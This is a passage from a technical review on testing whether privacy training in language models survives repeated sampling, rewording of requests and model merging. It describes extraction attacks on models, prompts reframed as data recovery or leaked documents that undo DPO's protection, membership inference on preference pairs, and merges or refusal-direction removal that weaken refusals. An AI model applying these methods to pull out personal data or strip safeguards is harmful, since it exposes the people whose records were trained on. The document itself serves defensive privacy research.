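If a model has a 1% chance of disclosing private information in each sampled response ($p = 0.01$), greedy decoding will probably produce a refusal. The chance of seeing at least one disclosure is 27.5% in 32 samples and just over 95% in 299.

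Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give a real example of memorized text that greedy decoding misses. They prompted a model with the start of a training passage and compared its continuation with the original. Greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens right but then diverged from the passage, because the correct next token was only the second most probable. Yet each sampled continuation had a 16.2% chance of matching the original in full, so thirteen samples have about a 90% chance of reproducing it at least once.

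They also showed that a tester who can read the model's probabilities doesn't need to sample. For 250 passages, they calculated the chance of extraction within 1,000 tries from a single query, then generated the 1,000 answers to check, and the two figures agreed. This method works for a fixed continuation of a fixed prompt. But a chat model can disclose Ruth Calder's address in many different sentences, and estimating their combined probability usually requires sampling.

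Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, provide a way to do that efficiently. Suppose the tester collects $n$ answers to one question and $c$ of them disclose the item. An unbiased estimate of the chance that $k$ answers would include at least one disclosure is:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

To estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ answers contains a disclosure, the tester subtracts from 1 the share of possible groups of $k$ collected answers that contain no disclosure. With 2 disclosures in 200 answers and $k = 32$, the estimate is 29.5%. Drawing only 32 answers and checking them for disclosures would give a more variable result because it uses less data.

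Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled repeatedly from models that had been through unlearning. Many appeared not to leak the forgotten information under greedy decoding, but leaked more as the number of samples grew. In one case they traced, once the model sampled the first token of the forgotten answer, it produced the rest with high confidence. DPO could leave the same pattern if it mainly changes the opening of a reply.

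Sampling makes a large difference with personal data too. Szep and colleagues tested this on hospital discharge reports, prompting the fine-tuned Llama model with only the text that preceded each name. The model produced one correct name with greedy decoding and 71 with 32 samples per prompt.

### Telling memory from guesswork

The same experiment shows that a count of correct names doesn't by itself measure what a model learned from the private reports. The original Llama model, which had never trained on those reports, produced 82 correct names under the same sampling. It gave 37 different names and the fine-tuned model gave 46, so fine-tuning may have added some, but a model can evidently get many patients' names right by generating common ones.

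Drawing more samples from a model makes it more likely that one will be correct by chance. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked several models for the new number of a Polish bus route formerly numbered 666. One model had never trained on the news article that contained the answer. Its greedy answer was gibberish, but at least one of its 64 samples gave the correct number, 669. To account for lucky guesses, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) sets a minimum probability below which a correct continuation doesn't count as memorised, and runs the same test on text from outside the training data.

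With email addresses, the prompt itself often contains a clue. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure the clue as the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt $p$ and the item $s$ share, divided by the length of the item:

$$c(s,p)=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

Overlap is the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt shares with the part of an email address before the @ sign, divided by the length of that part, ignoring punctuation. If Ruth Calder's address begins with "ruth.calder", the prompt contains all of that part and the overlap is 1. If it begins with "rcal47", the longest shared run is "cal", three characters out of six, and the overlap is 0.5.

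Luo and colleagues tested multilingual models on personal data in 32 languages. They had access to the models' pre-training corpus, so they knew which addresses it contained. Given the 100 tokens before each email address, the largest model reproduced 527 addresses, or 1.08%. The overlap between prompt and address averaged 0.90 for those and 0.50 for the rest. Almost none of the reproduced addresses had an overlap below 0.5. The models reproduced phone numbers only when the prompt already contained most of the digits, for instance in a fax number that differed by one or two digits. When the prompt gave just a person's details and asked for an email address, about 80% of the successes were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name.

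Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated how much personal data models memorise. That is convincing for tests that reward predictable addresses, but it doesn't show that the same is true of a company's fine-tuned model. They studied only pre-training, where models usually see a given record few times. Their main extraction tests also used greedy decoding, which misses items that sampling would find. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiments, fine-tuning raised the recovery of emails above what the original model could guess.

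Their method is still a necessary control. Zhang and Mireshghallah apply a version of it by discarding every address that fits a standard pattern, such as first name, dot, last name, or initial plus last name. A durability test should do the same, because a model could guess such an address without having memorized it. Guessable addresses may still show whether the model refuses to disclose them.

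Researchers can use decoys to estimate how many lucky guesses get past this filter. Zhang and Mireshghallah invented 100 people with Enron addresses, checked that none of the addresses appeared in the corpus, and asked the model for them along with the real ones. If a model "recalls" 3% of the decoys and 10% of the real addresses, about three in ten of its successes on real addresses could be luck. The comparison is fair only if the decoys are as easy to guess as the real addresses. Each decoy address consisted of a fragment of the name and two digits. A real address built on a nickname, such as "bob" for Robert, would be easier to guess and would still pass their filter.

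Decoys matter even more when the measure is log-likelihood. Luo and colleagues found that the probability of an address rose with its overlap with the prompt, and that the pattern was almost the same for addresses the model had never seen. A high probability alone is therefore weak evidence that the model remembers an address. The tester can instead rank the true address among 100 decoys of the same style and length. A model with no memory of the true address would rank it first about once in 101 times.

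### The models to compare with

To separate the effect of the privacy training from the effect of the merge, the tester needs to take a copy of the model from just before the privacy training and merge it in the same way, with the same settings. Decoys control only for guessing. Both copies have memorized the same addresses, so if the unprotected one reveals far more of them after the merge, the privacy training is still working. If both reveal about the same number, the training no longer adds any protection, even if that number is low.

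A second comparison model should have the same history except that it never saw the personal records. It is essential when the later training contains some of those records, because that training could teach the addresses afresh as well as bring them back. Dorna and colleagues retrain both models on the data in question and compare how much each one gains:

$$r=\frac{\text{gain of the model that never saw the data}}{\text{gain of the model trained to forget or withhold it}}$$

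If a little training on the staff records raises the extraction rate from 0% to 10% in the model not previously trained on them, and from 2% to 42% in the privacy-trained model, the ratio of the gains is 10/40, or 0.25. Fresh learning can explain about a quarter of the privacy-trained model's gain, and the rest suggests that the addresses were still in its weights. A ratio near 1 would mean that earlier exposure to the records gave the privacy-trained model no advantage.

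Fan and colleagues recommend testing retraining on forgotten material separately from fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, because methods that resist one may not resist the other. In their tests, methods that push a model's outputs away from the originals were more robust to retraining on part of the forgotten material, while methods that scramble the model's internal representation of that material were more robust to unrelated fine-tuning. Unrelated fine-tuning is closer to what most people do with a released model, and its results are easier to interpret. If the new data contains no staff records, the model that never saw them should still score no better than chance, so a rise in only the privacy-trained model's score suggests that it has recovered the records.

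The tester must also check that the model still works. Chen and colleagues found that gradient ascent, a crude form of unlearning that trains a model to do badly on the unwanted data, was the best of ten methods at resisting attempts to recover that data, scoring 0.881 out of 1. But the resulting model scored 0.066 for general usefulness, compared with 0.444 for a model that never saw the data, so it revealed little partly because it could hardly answer anything.

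Zhang and Mireshghallah checked for damaged memory with 60 multiple-choice questions on geography, history and biology. That is enough to detect a collapse but not a moderate decline, since a score of 80% on 60 questions has a margin of error of about ten points either way. A merge could also leave general knowledge intact but wipe out most of what the model learned from the company's records, including the addresses. Some of the questions should therefore cover harmless facts from the same records, such as which office handles invoices. If the model answers those correctly but no longer gives the addresses, damaged memory is a less likely explanation.

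### How much 200 names can show

Suppose that after the merge the tester asks for 200 addresses and gets none. If the true disclosure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{200}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 1.49%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 people in a company with 10,000 employees. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the tester would need to ask for about 3,000 addresses and get none.

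The calculation assumes that the 200 people are a random sample of everyone whose data the model holds. Asking for each address 32 times produces 6,400 answers, but they aren't independent, because the repeated answers add information only about the same 200 people.

It also doesn't account for random variation in training. Szep and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. When they supplied the first letter of each name, greedy decoding extracted an average of 45.6 correct names per run, with a standard deviation of 25.6. The run that gave 91 was therefore well above average. A tester who trains one model with DPO and merges it once sees only one result, and other seeds might give quite different ones, so the tester should repeat the whole sequence with several seeds.

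### A measure of retention

Durability can be expressed as the share of the original reduction in disclosure that remains after the change:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{E_{\text{before}}-E_{\text{modified}}}{E_{\text{before}}-E_{\text{aligned}}}$$

Here $E$ is the extraction rate before the privacy training, after it (aligned), and after the later change (modified). Suppose the company's model gives out 60% of the test addresses at first, 2% after DPO and 31% after the merge with the coding model. DPO cut disclosure by 58 points, and 29 of them remain:

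$$\frac{60-31}{60-2}=\frac{29}{58}=50\%$$

With 200 addresses, the 95% confidence interval for the last rate is about 25% to 38%. Even if the other two rates were exact, retention could be from 38% to 60%.

Retention is undefined if the privacy training had no effect, and unreliable if the effect was small. A model that went from 10% to 8% and then to 9% would also score 50%, even though the rise from 8% to 9% is only two addresses in 200. Retention goes above 100% if the change reduces disclosure further, and below zero if the model leaks more than it did before the privacy training. High retention can also hide a serious loss. If the merge had raised the rate from 2% to 4%, retention would be 97%, but the model would have disclosed twice as many people's addresses. The three rates should always appear beside the retention figure.

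Retention also counts any forgetting caused by the merge as an effect of the privacy training. Suppose the tester merges the unprotected copy in the same way and it then gives out 35% of the addresses, down from 60%. The privacy training made a difference of 58 points before the merge but makes a difference of only 4 points after it, or 7% of the original difference. Most of the apparent 50% retention came from the merge making the model forget addresses. If the merge had preserved more of what the company's model had learned, the merged model might have disclosed far more of them.

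## How much does preference training reduce disclosure before the model is changed?

Retention is informative only if the privacy training had substantially reduced disclosure. Szep and colleagues measured that reduction in the most detail, and their results varied widely. In a one-billion-parameter model, DPO cut the number of names an attacker could extract by two thirds in one run and by almost nothing in others. In an eight-billion-parameter model, it cut that number by more than 90%.

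### Financial documents and hospital reports

Szep and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B to sort about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages by type, and another on the German hospital discharge reports. They also trained models on 2,553 German pathology reports, but greedy decoding extracted no names from those models, and the researchers didn't apply DPO to them.

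Each DPO pair was built from a stretch of 20 tokens that contained at least two personal items, with the 150 tokens before it as the prompt. The rejected answer was the original text, and the preferred answer was the same text with placeholders for the personal items, so the model learned to continue the text without those items rather than refuse. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, told the model to withhold all personal data. Training used a $\beta$ of 0.01 because the common setting of 0.1 didn't produce enough masking. Learning rates of 0.000005 or more made the model mask too much and lose other abilities.

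The study compared DPO with three alternatives. UnDial, an unlearning method, lowers the model's scores for the tokens it should forget, then trains it to match the adjusted predictions. The study's regularisation method alternates ordinary fine-tuning with UnDial's loss on the personal data. Differential privacy adds noise during fine-tuning to limit the effect of any one record.

The table gives one run of each method on the hospital reports. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plans match the real ones, and the other columns count correct names. The attacker always supplies the text that preceded a name. The last column counts any name from the dataset, not just the one that came next.

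| Training | Task score | One answer, first letter supplied | 32 sampled answers | Any name in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.523 | 25 | 82 | 1,940 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.715 | 91 | 71 | 1,604 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.708 | 31 | 42 | 1,163 |
| Fine-tuning, then UnDial | 0.673 | 31 | 43 | 1,587 |
| Regularisation | 0.677 | 6,841 | not reported | 5,388 |
| Differential privacy | 0.699 | 30 | 91 | 161 |
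| Differential privacy, then DPO | 0.682 | 34 | 107 | 155 |

DPO cut the first-letter count from 91 to 31 and the sampled count from 71 to 42, and the follow-up plans hardly got worse. UnDial matched DPO on both counts but harmed the plans more. Regularisation made disclosure much worse, with the model giving 6,841 correct names, though only 142 of them were distinct.

DPO also brought the sampled count well below the original model's 82, so it must have suppressed both names the model could guess and any it had memorised. This is expected, because the preference pairs reward a placeholder wherever a name would otherwise come next.

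DPO training also reduced disclosure on the financial documents, but with a larger loss of accuracy. With greedy decoding, the original model gave 3,402 correct names, the fine-tuned model 3,601 and the DPO-trained model 2,616. Accuracy at sorting the documents fell from 87.2% to 79.2%. UnDial's result is unclear because the main results list 2,717 names and a breakdown by data type lists 4,031, at almost the same accuracy.

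DPO reduced the number of correct street addresses from 990 to 295, but the number of correct emails only from 2,695 to 2,586. The original model already produced 2,176 correct emails before fine-tuning, so DPO reversed about a fifth of the increase. One possible reason for the small drop in emails is that many of the dataset's invented emails resemble "janedoe@mail.com", so the model could build them from a name in the preceding text without having memorized them.

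### Why DPO and differential privacy did well on different measures

DPO should reduce even the unlikely disclosures that repeated sampling finds, because its preference pairs favour a placeholder over a name in every context they cover. Differential privacy limits what the model can learn from each record but doesn't train it to avoid names, so it can still guess common ones. Under sampling, the model trained with differential privacy produced 91 correct names, close to the original model's 82.

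Differential privacy also protects individual records rather than the people they describe. Szep and colleagues point out that it limits disclosure of who contributed a record but does not consider whom the text is about. If a patient's name appears in ten reports, the model can learn a little of it from each.

Differential privacy produced the fewest names in the last column of the table, 161, but that low count may reflect worse writing as well as better privacy. These models sometimes repeated themselves when given the preceding text, and repetitive answers contain few names. A stricter privacy setting should also have leaked less, yet it produced 1,143 names.

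Applying DPO after differential privacy kept the low count in that column, but under sampling the combined model gave 107 names, more than with either method alone. DPO also settled at a higher loss when it started from the differentially private model. Szep and colleagues suggest that the earlier training limited how far DPO could improve the model. They tried only one combination, so other settings might work better.

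### Random seeds, model size and wording

Over five seeds, DPO cut the average first-letter count by about a third, from 45.6 to 31.0. Without the seed that had an unusually high count of 91 before DPO, the average fell from about 34 to 31, and with one seed the count rose from 36 to 38. The average number of different names fell only from 14 to 13. At this size, DPO's effect on what greedy decoding extracts is hard to distinguish from random variation. Szep and colleagues report sampled counts for only one seed, so DPO's better result under sampling is also uncertain.

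The results were much clearer for larger models. At three billion parameters, DPO cut the sampled count from 133 to 25 with almost no change in the task score. At eight billion, it cut the sampled count from 226 to 14 and the first-letter count from 48 to 3, while the task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. Differential privacy did not lower the sampled count at eight billion, where it was 264. These are single runs, but the DPO differences are too large to dismiss easily.

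DPO's protection may depend on how the attacker words the request. Szep and colleagues put the preceding text inside a prompt that described a data recovery task and asked the one-billion-parameter model to reproduce the continuation. When any name in the dataset counted, the fine-tuned model gave 46,186 names and the DPO-trained model gave 45,124, so DPO's reduction shrank from 27% to 2%. With a prompt that imitated a leaked confidential document, the DPO-trained model gave slightly more names than the fine-tuned one.

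The original model gave 45,637 names under the data recovery prompt, so most of this output was guesswork. The result shows that a new wording could undo the model's general reluctance to write names, but not that memorised names came back. When the attacker also supplied the first letter and wanted one particular name, DPO kept some of its advantage, with 23 names against 29.

### Training compared with a system prompt

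Prompt wording can also help the defender. In the NeurIPS 2024 LLM Privacy Challenge, defenders received an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that the organisers had fine-tuned on synthetic chats full of personal data. *MEL-PETs Defense for the NeurIPS 2024 LLM Privacy Challenge Blue Team Track* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry that didn't use preference training. The team fine-tuned the model further on chats with the personal data masked, then added a system prompt instructing it never to continue a text for the user.

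Preference training reduced the success rate of the organisers' standard attack from 3.91% to 2.98%. Adding the system prompt reduced it to 0.06%, or 12 of 19,337 items. The contrast was clearest for dates, where the attack recovered 375 of 1,024 from the original model, 374 after preference training and 1 with the system prompt added. Scores on a general knowledge test did not fall.

The prompt was written to block this attack, in which the attacker asks the model to continue a text, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverer request might get past it. A company that runs its own assistant can use such a prompt, but the prompt isn't part of the weights, so someone who downloads the model and merges it can leave it out.

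### Mixing privacy pairs into ordinary preference training

Yang and colleagues tested whether privacy pairs still help when they are only part of the preference data. They trained two small Gemma models by DPO on 500 pairs about helpfulness and 500 about harmlessness, then repeated the training with different numbers of privacy pairs added. The privacy pairs contained 100 invented identifiers.

The canary score is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the hidden part of an identifier, given the visible part. The membership inference test on the larger model is scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the test ranks a pair used in training above one that wasn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

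| Privacy pairs added | Canary score, 270 million parameters | Canary score, 2 billion parameters | Membership AUROC, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.95 | −7.35 | 0.804 |
| 269 | −9.49 | −11.76 | 0.608 |
| 538 | −9.71 | −12.62 | 0.629 |
| 1,076 | −10.64 | −31.91 | 0.596 |

Even the smallest addition made each token of an identifier about 80 times less likely, on average, in the larger model. Accuracy on the helpfulness pairs stayed about the same. Accuracy on the harmlessness pairs fell steadily in the smaller model but not in the larger one. It was below 50% throughout in both models, so neither had learned much about harmlessness.

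The canary result is seriously limited as evidence about memorised data, because Yang and colleagues never planted the identifiers in the models beforehand, and the model trained without privacy pairs had never seen them. DPO therefore lowered the probability of strings that appeared only in rejected answers, which may be easier than suppressing an address that a model has learned from company records.

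The score of −31.91 could even reveal the identifiers if it is far enough below the scores of similar strings. Scoring such strings as decoys would settle this, but the experiment didn't include any. It also tested only the identifiers from the privacy pairs, so it doesn't show whether the effect extends to new ones.

Each training run lasted only 100 steps, too few to guarantee that every identifier appeared in training. Yang and colleagues also didn't try to extract the identifiers, so it is unknown whether the lower scores would have changed what the models wrote.

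The fall in AUROC is less impressive than it looks. With 1,076 privacy pairs, the test still scored 0.806 on the helpfulness pairs and 0.813 on the harmlessness pairs, about the same as with no privacy pairs. It scored 0.493 on the privacy pairs, and including them in the test set probably lowered the overall AUROC. With 269 privacy pairs, the scores on the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs fell to 0.659 and 0.681, but these figures come from small samples and three seeds.

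### DPO against KTO

There is very little evidence on whether DPO or KTO reduces disclosure more. Lu and colleagues tested both on the same models, but before merging, models trained with either method disclosed at most 3.5% of the emails, which leaves almost no room for a difference to show.

*Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) also compares DPO and KTO, on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. KTO got the higher average score at both privacy levels tested. But the method protects the privacy of the labels that mark answers as good or bad, by randomising them, and the score measures how well the trained model performs, not whether it would disclose an address.

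### The preference data can leak too

If the company uses Ruth Calder's real address in its rejected answers, DPO trains the model on the very text it is meant to withhold. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested whether an attacker could tell which preference pairs a developer had used. For a candidate pair, the attacker calculates:

$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

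These are the same two ratios that DPO training pushes apart, so a large difference suggests that the pair was in the training data.

On Stack Exchange questions and answers, the attack on a DPO-trained Mistral 7B model had an AUROC of 0.93 for whole pairs and 0.76 for rejected answers alone. Both figures were 0.52 for a model trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in the older procedure, where the language model never trains on the pairs directly.

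The attack was much weaker on film reviews, scoring only 0.56 on whole pairs for the DPO-trained Mistral model. The model learned to prefer positive reviews so quickly that it treated new pairs much like its training pairs. Privacy pairs also follow a simple rule, which may be why Yang and colleagues got near-chance results on their privacy pairs. But their test measured whether an attacker could tell if a pair was in the training data, not whether an attacker could pick the true identifier out of a list of decoys.

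The attacker needs a reference model for comparison, and the company is unlikely to publish a copy that gives out staff addresses, but withholding that copy may not offer much protection. When Feng and colleagues attacked a seven-billion-parameter model using a three-billion-parameter model from the same family as the reference, the AUROC for pairs fell only from 0.91 to 0.88. Their theoretical analysis also implies that the risk is higher for small datasets, and a company's set of privacy pairs would probably be small. Still, the attack can only confirm an address the attacker already suspects.

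Developers can add randomness to the training to protect the pairs. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports performance comparable to ordinary DPO with a formal privacy guarantee for each preference record. Because the guarantee covers individual records, it would be weaker for Ruth Calder if her address appeared in several pairs. The company could avoid this problem by using invented addresses, but it would then rely on the model learning to withhold addresses in general, including real ones that weren't in the privacy training.

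## Does the protection survive merging with harmless models?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model trained with DPO or KTO to protect privacy still withholds the data after being merged with a harmless model. Lu and colleagues merged such models with one built to attack them. Evidence about ordinary merges therefore has to come from studies of safety refusals, toxicity scores and memorised news articles. It suggests that merging keeps what both models learned and weakens what only one of them learned. In the example, only the company's model learned Ruth Calder's address and learned to withhold it, so merging may weaken both.

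### How a merge combines the weights

For $M$ models with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$, the weighted average is:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\theta_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i=1$$

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line. With $\Omega$ for the angle between the two sets of weights and $t$ for the share given to the second model:

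$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1+\frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_2$$

For two models fine-tuned from the same parent, SLERP differs little from plain averaging. If their weights have a cosine similarity of 0.99, an equal SLERP merge multiplies each model's weights by 0.501 instead of 0.5.

Task arithmetic works with task vectors. A task vector $\tau_i$ is a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of its base model $\theta_0$, and $\lambda_i$ is its merge weight:

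$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\theta_0+\sum_i\lambda_i\tau_i$$

When the merge weights add up to 1, this gives the same model as the weighted average. They don't have to, so a team can also add two task vectors at full strength.

TIES and DARE change the task vectors before adding them. TIES sets the smallest entries of each vector to zero. Where some of the remaining entries would raise a weight and others would lower it, TIES keeps only the group with the larger total. DARE drops entries at random and scales up the others to compensate, so if it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the rest by ten.

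TIES could be worse for privacy training than DARE. Lee's and Yang's groups both found that DPO worked through many small changes, and the trimming step in TIES removes small changes first. If learning the company's records changed some weights a lot and DPO changed many others a little, TIES might preserve more of what the model learned about the records than of its training to withhold them. Nobody seems to have tested this.

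Song and Zheng give a bound that helps explain why averaging works at all. For a loss $\mathcal{L}$ whose gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}})\le\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2}+\frac{L}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Models with a common parent are close together, so the last term is small. But the bound is weak for a skill that only one model has. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the company's privacy pairs, the company's model has a low loss, but the coding model, which never trained on them, may have a high one. The bound then guarantees only that the merged model's loss will not be much higher than the average of the two.

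### Scaling the address and the refusal together

The company trained its model in two stages, first on its records and then with DPO, so its task vector is the sum of two changes:

$$\tau_{\text{company}}=\tau_{\text{domain}}+\tau_{\text{align}}$$

This is exactly true of the weights. A merge that gives the company's model a coefficient of 0.8 multiplies both parts, the records and the refusals, by 0.8. The team has only the sum of the two parts, so it can't weaken one without weakening the other.

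We can illustrate how this might affect the model's answers with the margin for withholding, which we define as the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the disclosure. (The margin in the DPO loss is different, because it measures change since the start of training.) Suppose the base model's margin is zero, training on the records lowers it by 1, and the privacy training raises it by 3. The company's model then has a margin of +2, so a refusal is about 7.4 times as likely as the disclosure.

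Now assume that effects on the margin add linearly in proportion to merge weight. At a weight of 0.8, the company's model contributes +1.6, and a refusal is still about five times as likely as the disclosure. A partner with the remaining weight of 0.2 can reverse this only if its own contribution is below −8:

$$0.8\times(+2)+0.2\times x<0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x<-8$$

A contribution of −8 would mean the partner model's training had shifted the odds towards disclosure by a factor of about 3,000. There is no reason to expect training on code to do that for an address that wasn't in the data. On this assumption, merging with a harmless model weakens the protection but doesn't break it.

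Merging weakens the protection more if the partner model has also learned the address. Suppose the finance department has its own model, trained on the same staff records but without privacy training, so that it contributes −1 to the margin. An equal-weight merge still has a margin of +0.5, but the margin turns negative once the protected model's weight falls below a third, even though nobody involved intends any harm.

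These sums are only as reliable as their linear assumption. Merging combines weights linearly, but a neural network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, and the records and the refusals could fade at different rates.

### Refusals that both models share

In an early study of how merging affects refusals, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (*Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, 2024) found that merging specialised models into a safety-trained one could make it less safe, and that a misaligned model could pass its behaviour on to the merged model. They measured safety with a classifier that judged answers to a fixed set of harmful prompts. Ma, Shi and colleagues (*When Skills Meet Safety*, 2026) have since run a larger and more controlled comparison.

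Ma and colleagues merged three safety-trained chat models of seven or eight billion parameters, each with either a mathematics skill or a fine-tune whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They used four merging methods and five merge weights from 0.2 to 1, which produced 120 merged models. They sent each one 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers both labelled it unsafe. This rule matched the researchers' own hand labels on 84 of 100 answers.

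The results varied by chat model. Before merging, Qwen complied with 20% of the requests, Llama with 17% and Mistral with 48%. Merging Qwen or Llama with a mathematics model lowered compliance at every merge weight, to as little as 9% for Qwen and 7% for Llama. Ma and colleagues attribute most of this drop to how the classifiers handled copyright requests, so it probably isn't a real improvement in safety. Mistral, which had the weakest safety training, complied more often after merging with either kind of partner, at rates between 51% and 65%. Merging with the refusal-removed partner raised compliance to 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama.

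The merging method made little difference, with the four methods' average compliance rates differing by at most 3.5 percentage points. This is some evidence against the worry about TIES, although it concerns refusals of harmful requests, not personal data.

Merging with other harmless models preserved the protection less well than merging with a mathematics model. A Qwen model merged with a coding skill complied with 24% of the requests, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Merged with a general instruction-following skill trained on the public Alpaca dataset, it complied with 28%. That rise is harder to attribute to chance, and the dataset was not designed to weaken refusals.

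By contrast, the merged models in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) complied with none of the harmful requests when there was no attack. The paper merged ten pairs of task models at each of two Llama-2 sizes.

These findings are mostly reassuring about refusals, but they may not carry over to the company's case. In both studies, the partners were fine-tuned versions of the same safety-trained chat model, so the safety training was already in both halves of the merge. Let $a$ be the change made by safety training, and let $u$ and $v$ be the changes made by two later skills. Averaging gives:

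$$\alpha(\theta_0+a+u)+(1-\alpha)(\theta_0+a+v)=\theta_0+a+\alpha u+(1-\alpha)v$$

If both models have $a$, averaging them shrinks the skills but leaves $a$ at full strength. If only the first model has $a$, the average contains $\alpha a$. Merging therefore scales the privacy training by $\alpha$, because the public coding model has never had it.

The team could avoid shrinking the protection by leaving the company's model at full weight and adding only the coding model's task vector, which is closer to what Ma and colleagues did. In the one-number illustration, a coding vector with a weight of 0.2 would then reverse the margin of +2 only if its contribution before weighting were below −10. This recipe also keeps the address at full strength, so its privacy would depend entirely on the model still refusing to reveal it.

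### A repair that needs the unsafe model

Ma and colleagues also propose a way to repair merges. They subtract the weights of a refusal-removed version of the chat model from those of the original, and use the difference to find the directions in weight space that produce refusals. They then remove the part of the partner's task vector that lies along those directions and add the rest to the chat model.

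The table shows how often merged Qwen models comply with harmful requests. Qwen alone complies with 20% of them. Overlap is the share of the partner's task vector, measured by squared length, that lies along the refusal directions.

| Partner | Overlap | Plain merge | Repaired merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding skill | 0.001 | 24% | not reported |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.034 | 28% | 29% |
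| Refusal-removed model | 0.993 | 46% | 18% |
| Model trained on examples to stop refusing | 0.001 | 47% | 45% |

The repair undid the damage from the refusal-removed partner without lowering the score on a mathematics test. It did the same for Llama, reducing the figure from 31% to 18%, and returned Mistral from 59% to its original 48%. But the researchers had found the refusal directions using a model made by the same recipe as that partner, which partly explains why the partner's vector overlapped with them almost completely. The repair did nothing for the Alpaca partner, the only harmless partner that needed it. It also failed on a partner that had lost its refusals through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. That partner's vector barely overlapped with the refusal directions, so a partner can erode refusals by changing quite different weights.

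In a privacy version of the repair, the company's model from before DPO would take the place of the refusal-removed model, but the company can't publish it. It can't publish the difference between its two models either, because anyone could subtract that from the released model to recover the earlier one. Publishing even the main directions of the difference might do harm. When Ma and colleagues removed only the strongest refusal direction in each layer of Qwen, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 20% to 64%, while its mathematics and general knowledge scores held. Only the company could use such a repair, on merges it carries out itself.

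### Safety training in only one of the models

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, studied merges where only one model had safety training. They merged instruction-tuned models with the pre-trained models they came from to reduce the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes, and they also checked safety. Because the pre-trained model is the base, giving the instruction-tuned model a weight of 0.9 is roughly equivalent to multiplying its task vector by 0.9. This isolates the effect of scaling from any effect of a partner model's own training.

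The table gives scores on ToxiGen, a hate speech test on which higher scores are safer. For Gemma, it also gives the percentage of explicit instructions the model followed correctly.

| Weight of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma-3-12B, safety | Gemma-3-12B, instructions followed | Qwen2.5-7B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
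| 0.8 | 58.1 | 67.1 | 58.0 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.1 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 |

At a weight of 0.9, Gemma's safety score was 58.2, whereas a proportional loss would have left it at about 82. The merge kept only about 35% of the safety gain from instruction tuning, but 98% of the gain in following instructions. Qwen lost all of its safety gain at the same weight. Qwen's merged models all scored 1 to 2.5 points below the base model on safety, although Hu and colleagues say that no merged model was less safe than the base model.

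A team that chose the merge weight by ordinary benchmarks would do even worse on safety. Hu and colleagues found that larger models often did best on knowledge questions at weights of 0.4 to 0.5, and that 0.5 was a good default across benchmarks. But at 0.5, Gemma's safety score returned to its level before any instruction tuning. Raising the weight above 1 would not solve the problem, because performance collapsed. At a weight of 2, the model they tested followed only 10.3% of instructions.

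This is inconclusive evidence against the linear assumption. ToxiGen doesn't test refusals or personal data, and Gemma's score barely moved between weights of 0 and 0.5, which looks like a floor effect. A score that counts answers can also fall sharply while the log-probabilities change smoothly, if many of the safe answers were only slightly more probable than the unsafe ones. A company can't rule out in advance that its model's refusals have equally small margins.

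The same shape of loss would be serious in the one-number illustration. Suppose that at a merge weight of 0.9 the privacy training kept only 35% of its effect, as Gemma's safety score did, while the effect of training on the records fell in proportion. The margin would be:

$$0.35\times 3-0.9\times 1=+0.15$$

The linear assumption gives +1.8. If the value were +0.15 instead, a refusal would be only slightly more likely than the disclosure, and a partner model with a weight of 0.1 could make the disclosure more likely if its contribution before weighting were below −1.5.

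Hu and colleagues also measured hazardous knowledge, which hardly changed across the blends even though the safer behaviour disappeared. Qwen's score stayed between 60.7 and 62.5, close to the pre-trained model's 60.8. But both models in that merge had this knowledge from pre-training. Ruth Calder's address is in only one of the models, so merging could weaken the merged model's recall of it as well as the protection.

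### Does the merged model still know the address?

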